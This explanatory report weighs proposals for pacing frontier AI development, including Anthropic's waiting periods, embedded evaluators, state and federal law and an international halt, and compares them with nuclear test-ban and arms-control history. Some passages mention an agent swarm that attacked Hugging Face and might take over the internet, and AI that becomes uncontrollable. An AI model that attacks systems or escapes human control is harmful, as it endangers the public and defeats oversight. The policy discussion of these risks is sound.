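Independent experts can also be wrong. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret Anthropic's data and that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

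A developer could combine the three by waiting at least 60 days, continuing to wait if a specified test gives a worrying or unclear result, and letting an outside panel settle disputes about the test. The developer could extend the wait alone but would need the panel's agreement to shorten it. These rules would prevent a broken benchmark from ending the wait early. They could also delay a safe model for months, so the panel would need enough staff to decide quickly and a duty to explain its decisions.

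## Which should come first: verification, law or a slowdown?

Most plans for slowing AI development need a way to check what developers are doing, a law or agreement that binds them, and the slowdown itself. The plans differ on which should come first. A slowdown that has to wait for better checks may come too late, but one that starts without them may restrain only honest developers. The best order depends partly on the kind of slowdown, because a two-week wait inside one company needs far less checking than a worldwide halt.

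### Building the tools first

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition mentioned earlier. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because the world does not yet have "the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a slowdown.

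This request could win support from people who disagree about whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior safety staff at Google. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such common knowledge helps in a stag hunt, where each side holds back from cooperating because it doubts that the other will cooperate. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

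The letter doesn't specify the tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later proposed 23 preparatory measures. Under its plan, CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, would receive at least $84 million a year. CAISI and industry would lead a consortium to develop verification technology, including a data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would find ways to monitor computing power abroad without other countries' help, and American and Chinese officials would use their existing talks to prepare joint checks.

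IFP treats pacing as an if-then commitment. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into new applications, safety research or society's defences. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

The best argument for this order is that the preparations are useful even if the danger never arrives. If it does arrive, politicians will have a better option than a hurried measure. As an example of such a measure, Fist and Khan of IFP give a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also keep new computing power from speeding up economic growth or helping to solve social problems.

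The main risk is that verification tools come too late. IFP assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, but Anthropic's more recent figure was about four months. If verification takes two years to develop, task length would grow about elevenfold in that time at IFP's pace and 64-fold at Anthropic's. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Tools ready in late 2028 would be well ahead of the 2032 date but possibly too late for the 2028 one.

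Even when the tools are finished, someone must be willing to use them, and IFP leaves the thresholds for later. IFP also wants to extend America's lead over other countries, and a reader of Fist and Khan's essay objected that this could mean speeding up the research that pacing is supposed to restrain. IFP's export controls and better protection of model weights avoid this problem because they slow competitors down, but more electricity and data centres would speed up American developers.

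### Amodei's two plans

Amodei's September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and coordination with China. He wrote that these need not happen strictly in order, but he called the evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Verification would therefore start first but would not have to be complete before the other steps began. He also wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards while lawmakers worked on legislation, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Antitrust law may hinder some of those standards.

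Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. On his account, the period when a slowdown would help most is short and has already begun.

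Some possible global agreements require much more trust than others. An incident hotline with China, which Amodei praised the White House for setting up, requires little. An agreement on the pace of development would require each country to check the other's laboratories. Amodei raised the idea of a global pause as part of such an agreement but called the agreement "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In the meantime, he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, so that they could slow down without falling behind.

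His November essay concentrated on American law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the five principles in some detail:

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it licensed, would test models and the protection of their weights. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
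3. Every frontier company would host embedded evaluators.
4. A new model could not help to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed.
5. A qualified agency, such as CAISI, would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements. It could block a model that did not meet them, even if the danger was not imminent.

A law of this kind would bind every American frontier developer, so a careful company would no longer lose ground to domestic rivals that take fewer precautions. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

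The main risk of putting law first is that lawmakers set the wrong limit. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in October shows how this could happen. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full text became public, or possibly two days after the first report of it, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change the wording on state law.

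Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the November essay but thought the October bill was a better guide to what Anthropic wanted, according to Common Dreams (2026). He said Anthropic could prove him wrong by supporting a strong bill. This is a fair test because the essay named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period.

A critic quoted by Hot Air objected that the draft could cover much smaller companies because it defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. The critic says today's largest models need roughly 10^27, about 100 times as many. Amodei's fifth principle would partly avoid this problem by using capability thresholds, which an agency could revise, instead of caps on computing power.

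Capability is also hard to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed pacing AI development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity can keep improving after exam scores reach their maximum, but it is a poor measure of what a model learns in later training or whether it can hack. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could give companies official backing to carry on.

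### How much a waiting period slows progress

The waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because it depends only on a date. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, so the company could end its own 14-day wait.

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each generation of models, and all capabilities research stops during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days, so progress slows by 14/134, or about 10%. A 60-day wait slows it by 60/180, or 33%, and a 90-day wait by 90/210, or 43%. In general, if building takes G days and the wait is W days, progress slows by W/(G + W).

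These are upper limits because the rule covers only the new model. Staff can keep working, and so can older models that have completed their own wait. If staff and older models together work at two-thirds of the speed the new model would allow, they do 60 days' worth of research during the 90-day wait. The wait then delays research by only 30 days, and progress slows by 30/150, or 20%.

| Wait | Slowdown if all capabilities research stops | Slowdown if older models keep research at two-thirds speed | Most rounds of self-improvement a year |
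|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 4% | 26 |
| 60 days | 33% | 14% | 6 |
| 90 days | 43% | 20% | 4 |

The last column assumes that building a generation takes almost no time, so only the wait limits the number of rounds a year (365/14, or about 26, for the 14-day wait). A developer could still use an older model to build several new ones during a single wait. If older models are already good enough to make large advances, the cap will limit progress less than it appears to.

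When the wait starts also matters. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise, which covers the first 14 days "after training" a model. A nearly finished model might therefore help with research before the wait begins, unless the rule also covers models still in training.

Anthropic exempts safety and security work. This is sensible, because the best model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws, and the time does little good if nobody can use it to make the model safer. But some safety work also makes a model more useful, such as a technique that makes it follow instructions more reliably. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which projects qualify for the exemption, and that the essay does not say anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the model. Embedded evaluators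 could review such a log, so this weakness would be fairly easy to fix.

A longer wait also gives evaluators more time. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, or 77 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Fourteen days would probably allow only a first look.

The length of the wait determines whether a company can adopt it alone without falling too far behind. On the assumptions in the first column of slowdowns, a year of 14-day waits would put a developer at most about five weeks behind where it would have been, and a year of 90-day waits about five months behind. According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leading company that adopted the longer wait alone could lose its lead.

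Häggström thinks this is no excuse, because a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome whatever its rivals do. He calculates that if six more generations would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI, 14-day waits would postpone that point by at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

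According to The Straits Times, Amodei replied that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. That is true, but at today's pace, a 14-day wait is more useful for testing the rule than for slowing development.

### Halting first

Some critics think any plan that lets development continue is too risky. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international halt on progress towards superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at everything. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods.

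The coalition, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips (Nvidia H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in total) in monitored facilities. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips.

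One clear advantage of halting early is that a halt governments can enforce now may not be enforceable later, as chips spread and algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues also set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

Calling this "halt first" simplifies the proposal, because the checks would start at the same time as the halt. Inspectors would initially have physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant ways to monitor them. The proposal also includes a staged route to the full agreement. The main risk is that the early checks miss something.

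A rough calculation shows how much they could safely miss. If one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit. Ten such groups could reach it in six months if their owners could train one model across all of them. But today's largest runs are a thousand times the limit, so matching one in six months would take about 10,000 hidden groups.

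This gives inspectors a large margin for error, but better algorithms would gradually shrink it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then in a little over six years a training run at the limit would be as powerful as today's largest. The halt therefore depends on restricting research, which is much harder to check than a warehouse full of chips.

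Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement has major drawbacks. It would mean giving up beneficial AI and America's lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the agreement might create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else did.

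Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a domestic version. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place.

The best argument for the bill's pause is that it would make developers want Congress to finish legislating quickly. They can now carry on while Congress argues, so delay does them little harm. But opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking the regulations, while foreign developers continued. The permanent ban would also need a precise definition of superintelligence, since existing models already outperform most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others.

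### Arguments against any slowdown

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hot Air makes the same case, arguing that an American law would not bind Chinese developers and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese models can also be up to 30 times cheaper to use.

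This objection to a purely national slowdown is the hardest to answer. The estimates given earlier put China's developers about four to six months behind, and a small gap on one index doesn't mean that China is equally close overall. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve that lead, but they may make the cooperation he also wants less likely. China's state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at holding China back. But China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, so the two governments may share at least some of the concern.

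Others object to who is proposing the rules. David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues. Amodei replied, according to Fortune (2026), that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets. The low threshold in the October draft makes that reply less convincing than it was in August.

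Sacks also complained in June that Anthropic warned of catastrophe and then raced ahead, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. In the same article, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the company's talk of a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric before its stock market listing. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait, which weakens the charge, though neither step has required much sacrifice so far.

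Hot Air adds that the law would give power to evaluators who belong to the same social and funding networks as Anthropic's founders. Some of those ties exist, which is a good reason for the government to choose and license evaluators itself. But the claim that Anthropic controls the evaluators is much harder to believe, because METR publicly criticised the company two weeks before its listing.

Another objection is that the danger remains uncertain. IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's later finding at Anthropic has weakened this argument, but it came from one company and covered well-specified tasks. A slowdown would also delay new medicines and economic growth. These are good arguments against an indefinite halt, but much weaker ones against logging how companies use their newest models.

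### What outsiders would need to check

No single order suits every kind of slowdown, because each needs different evidence.

| Slowdown | What outsiders must check | Who could check it now |
|---|---|---|
| A wait before a new model helps to build others | Records of which jobs used the model | Embedded evaluators |
| A delay until safeguards are good enough | Test results and the safeguards themselves | Evaluators and government agencies, with a lot of uncertainty |
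| A national limit on training | Computing power used in large data centres | A regulator with the power to inspect them |
| A worldwide halt | The location and use of AI chips in every relevant country | No existing body |

Only the last row depends on verification technology that doesn't exist yet. A waiting period could start now, with an evaluator in each company, and would give governments time to prepare for a wider agreement.

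That time is limited. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese keep advancing as fast as the Americans would have without waits. If waits of 60 to 90 days slowed the Americans by 33% to 43%, the lead would last 14 to 18 months. If older models reduced the slowdown to between 14% and 20%, the lead would last two and a half to three and a half years. The estimate leaves out export controls and the possibility that Chinese developers would slow down because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

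The most promising order is therefore to require the waits and logs by law, start building the tools for checking chips at the same time, and let an agency change the length of the wait as evidence comes in. An international limit could follow if the tools worked. This plan would be inadequate if the next few generations of AI were already uncontrollable. Häggström and the MIRI researchers would then be right that development has to stop before anyone can check it properly.

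### Do existing rules bind developers to their own policies?

Some of the simpler steps are already law. In June, Amodei noted that California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and system cards. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

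| Rule | Legal force | Does it bind a developer to its own policy? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, for the framework the developer publishes under the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Largely as in California, which it closely follows |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The Act is law, and the code is a voluntary way to comply with it | Yes, for companies that sign the code's safety chapter |
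| White House Accord | Voluntary | No |

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its framework could face a fine of up to $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model. It may also change the framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

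But the company also decides what goes into the framework. As Nathan Calvin complained, Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker document for legal compliance, so the law doesn't automatically enforce its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Even a law that did enforce that policy wouldn't require a delay when one careless rival is close to an equally capable model, because the policy doesn't require one. Fines for broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less.

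Anthropic's own proposal for federal law has the same limitation. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic asks Congress to make developers "develop, publish, and follow" a safety framework and issue a risk report at least every six months. This would make companies more honest about their decisions, but it wouldn't set a minimum standard for them. Amodei's November principles would go further by having an agency set the thresholds.

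The EU's rules come closest to a legal if-then commitment. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice must also set out in advance which risks they consider acceptable, and proceed only if a model's risks are within those limits. Companies still propose their own limits, but European regulators can question whether those limits are adequate. METR (2025) has published an example framework based mainly on the safety chapter.

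No court can enforce the White House Accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". He and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

None of these rules requires developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic could make its 14-day wait enforceable in California by adding it to its legal framework, though it could later remove the commitment. A federal minimum standard would do more, because it could help satisfy the conditions in companies' own policies. Anthropic has promised that if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their safety measures and delay until it does.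 A law requiring those competitors to contain the risk, with evaluators to confirm that they had, could supply that evidence and bring the promise into effect.

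## How did arms-control agreements order their steps?

In an arms-control agreement, the parties usually have to stop doing something, find a way to check that the others have stopped, and make the promise binding. Nuclear testing is the best case for studying the order of these three steps, because governments negotiated over it for about 40 years and tried most of the possible orders. In other cases, one state moved first on its own, the parties exchanged concessions in small stages, or new weapons made a limit obsolete.

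### The test moratorium of 1958–61

In May 1955, as radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests alarmed people around the world, the Soviet Union proposed a test ban. The Soviet and Western governments soon disagreed about what should come first. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that nobody could test a bomb in secret, so governments could ban tests at once without inspectors. President Eisenhower replied that monitors outside the Soviet Union could be certain of detecting only the largest explosions in so vast a country. Until January 1959, the United States and Britain also made a test ban conditional on progress in other kinds of disarmament.

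In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing but reserved the right to resume if the others continued. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to tell explosions from earthquakes.

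The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations began. He said he would renew the halt each year if the inspection system was working and other arms-control talks were making progress. All three nuclear powers hurried through more tests that autumn. After 3 November 1958, none of them tested for almost three years.

This moratorium had no agreed text. Each government had stated its own conditions, and these soon diverged. In December 1959, Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer bound but would give notice before testing. Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, promised not to resume testing unless the West did. France had made no such promise and held its first test in February 1960.

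On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested, so Khrushchev broke the condition he had set. Burr and Montford point to pressure from the Soviet military and to the Berlin crisis. The United States followed within two weeks. Britain was more hesitant, and Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds no strong lobbying for tests from its military or atomic scientists. The two superpowers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the 231 atmospheric tests they and Britain had conducted from 1953 to 1958.

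The halt kept fallout down for three years while negotiators worked. But it required no notice and set no penalty for resuming tests, and the side that resumed first was able to prepare in secret.

### The partial ban of 1963

The negotiations stalled over how many inspections a year each side would allow. In the early 1960s the United States proposed 20, based on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. It later said it could accept seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

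The American figure implies about 100 unidentified events a year. Suppose that five of them were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a 31% chance, and 20 would have a 68% chance. Inspectors would do better in practice, because they would go to the most suspicious sites. But the two sides were deadlocked over two fairly weak checks, though either might have deterred a government that feared exposure.

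The number of inspections was probably not the main obstacle. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". By his account, inspections would have exposed this weakness even if the Soviet Union kept every promise. Some American officials valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. New American data had also suggested that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the scientists had thought in 1958, but Burr and Montford note that this turned out to be wrong.

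In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted a narrower test ban of a kind he had rejected the year before. It covered tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, where both sides agreed they could already detect violations from a distance. It left out underground tests, the only ones that needed inspectors. After eight years of talks, the negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. It took effect on 10 October, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it.

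The treaty's narrow scope had drawbacks. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but say it also helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere.

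The three original parties had promised to keep working towards a complete ban. They had also given themselves a veto over amendments. When other countries tried in 1991 to extend the treaty to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block the change.

### The yield limit of 1974

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two sides negotiated the treaty in five weeks. The limit was high but had some effect, since he counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above it in the years just before it applied.

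The negotiators knew that neither side could measure the other's tests precisely from a distance. Explosions of the same yield produce stronger or weaker seismic waves depending on the rock, so estimating the yield requires information about the site. The negotiators therefore agreed that each side would give the other geological data and the true yields of some past tests, but only when they exchanged ratifications.

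That exchange did not happen for 16 years. In 1976, both governments announced that they would observe the limit until they ratified the treaty, so the limit applied without the data needed to check it. The American press soon carried reports that the Soviet Union was cheating. For illustration, if estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a lawful 130-kiloton test could look like anything from 65 to 260 kilotons, and scientists could not prove that it was below the 150-kiloton limit. The accusations made ratification harder, but the data that might have resolved them would not be exchanged until the treaty was ratified.

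British seismologists used a method that allowed for the harder rock at the Soviet test site and gave lower yield estimates. The Americans eventually accepted that it was more accurate. Ifft says he still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident.

The two governments resolved the impasse by dealing with verification first. In 1986, President Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing if the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first helped improve verification of the existing treaty. Gorbachev agreed. In 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it to calculate the explosion's yield. The governments used this experience to write new verification rules, and the treaty came into force on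 11 December 1990.

By then there were few tests left to verify. Soviet experts monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the new rules, because Gorbachev had halted Soviet testing in 1991. The delay was also useful, since the 1990 checks were much stronger than those of 1974.

The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and no inspector could prove what a government intended by an explosion. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location, which they could check. They counted every explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test and covered all others in a separate treaty.

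### The 1996 ban and its 44 states

A treaty's entry-into-force rule, which is like an activation threshold, sets out who must ratify the treaty before it binds anyone. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has one of the strictest such rules. The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) explains that these states had nuclear weapons or the means to build them.

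*History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 35 of the 44 countries as having ratified. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect.

The rule gives each of the 44 states a veto. If each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. India, one of the 44, has never signed, and the rule may be one reason. India called it unprecedented and contrary to customary international law, but also objected that the nuclear powers had not promised to disarm by a fixed date.

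If the treaty had required only 35 ratifications, it would now be in force, but seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons would be outside it. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states among the 35.

The number of ratifications can also fall. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) notes that even after the treaty takes effect, a party may leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events have "jeopardized its supreme interests".

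Yet testing has almost stopped. By Kommersant's count, states carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and little more than ten since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it, carried out all the later tests. In November 1996 the signatories set up a commission to build the treaty's monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and the network's stations have been detecting explosions for many years. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

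The restraint on testing therefore depends on voluntary moratoria, which are under strain. On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that if one state resumed testing, others could follow.

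### Unilateral first steps

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a way for rivals to start reducing tensions without first reaching an agreement. One side announces a conciliatory step and carries it out. According to the Belfer Center's *bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side that takes it. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be bigger. If it doesn't, the first side has lost little and can stop.

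President Kennedy knew Osgood's book. On 10 June 1963, he promised to hold no more atmospheric tests unless another country held one first, and the partial test ban followed within two months. This sequence fits Osgood's theory, but nobody can say how much the pledge contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn and Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China.

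Two later unilateral steps drew different responses. On 6 August 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, until early 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, destroy most of them, and remove others from its ships, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later.

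Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, compare the two.

| | Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | American withdrawals, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between the two sides | Slowly recovering from the crisis of 1983 | Close, with the Cold War ending |
| Weapons programmes | The American build-up was under way and the Soviet one had slowed | Both had largely finished |
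| Recent agreements | Talks had just resumed | A major treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July |
| Cost of going back | Low, since tests could restart | High for the weapons destroyed |
| Reason for the other side to match it | Political goodwill | Savings during an economic crisis |

American officials had specific reasons to distrust the Soviet moratorium in 1985. They remembered how the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed testing in 1961, and some believed that it had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before stopping this time. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would leave the United States behind. Gorbachev had also written to Reagan only a day before announcing the moratorium publicly, which made it look like propaganda.

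In a secret memo of December 1986, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, senior Soviet officials wrote that the moratorium had brought political benefits but that continuing it might harm the country's security. They proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and to stop again whenever the United States did. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium nevertheless helped revive the talks that led to the 1988 experiments and the 1990 ratification. If so, the United States did respond, but years later and in a different form.

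In 1991, both leaders had to persuade doubters. Several senior Soviet officials suspected that Bush's offer was not genuine, but the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Bush also wanted to save money, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August he worried about who controlled Soviet weapons. Bidgood and Revill are unsure how much the state of the weapons programmes mattered here. The speed also had a drawback, because the two governments arranged no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had destroyed everything it had promised.

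Osgood's advice partly conflicts with the lessons Bidgood and Revill draw. A small, reversible step is safe for the side that takes it, but for that reason it may not convince a suspicious rival. Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, such as destroying weapons. These steps are more convincing, but a government can safely take them only when it no longer badly needs what it is giving up.

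Their third case shows another danger, that of a ban without inspections. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while secretly expanding its own programme.

### Action for action with North Korea

In a staged exchange, each side takes a step only when the other takes one of similar value. The United States tried this with North Korea twice. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactors in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. Inspectors would not determine how much plutonium it had already made until much of the construction was complete. Construction ran years late. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the fuel shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

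In September 2005, talks among six countries, including China and South Korea, produced a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons. The parties agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", but within a day they disagreed about the order, when North Korea insisted on receiving a reactor first. An American measure against a bank in Macau had also led to the freezing of about $25 million in North Korean funds. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

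An agreement of February 2007 divided the work into smaller steps. North Korea would shut its main reactor within 60 days and receive 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It would then disable its facilities and declare its nuclear programmes, and receive up to 950,000 more tons of oil or equivalent aid. North Korea shut the reactor late because it was waiting for its money from Macau. In June 2008 it handed over a declaration and blew up the reactor's cooling tower.

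The next exchange failed. The United States would not remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism until the two sides agreed how to verify the declaration. North Korea replied that verification belonged to a later stage, and began to reverse the steps it had already taken. The United States removed North Korea from the list in October 2008 after a partly oral understanding, but North Korea would not agree in writing to sampling. It left the talks in April 2009 and tested a second bomb the next month.

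The early stages worked because the actions were of modest value and each side could see what the other did. A cooling tower, for example, is easy to watch from a satellite. Problems began when North Korea had to reveal what it had, because samples could expose past production and could not be taken back. The parties had not agreed beforehand whether that step should come before or after the American concession.

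### Iran's gated relief

The agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with six powers and the European Union dealt with this problem in more detail. Iran had to act first by removing about two-thirds of its installed uranium-enriching centrifuges, sending most of its enriched uranium abroad, and filling the core of a reactor with concrete. Meanwhile, the United States and the European Union prepared the legal orders for lifting their main nuclear sanctions. These orders took effect on 16 January 2016, the same day that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had finished. Iran took the larger risk, but it knew exactly what it had to do to have the sanctions lifted, and that an outside body would decide whether it had done so.

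The restrictions on the number of centrifuges would begin to loosen after about a decade, and the caps on enrichment and on the stockpile would end after 15 years. Supporters expected trust to grow in that time, but critics objected that Iran could wait for the limits to expire.

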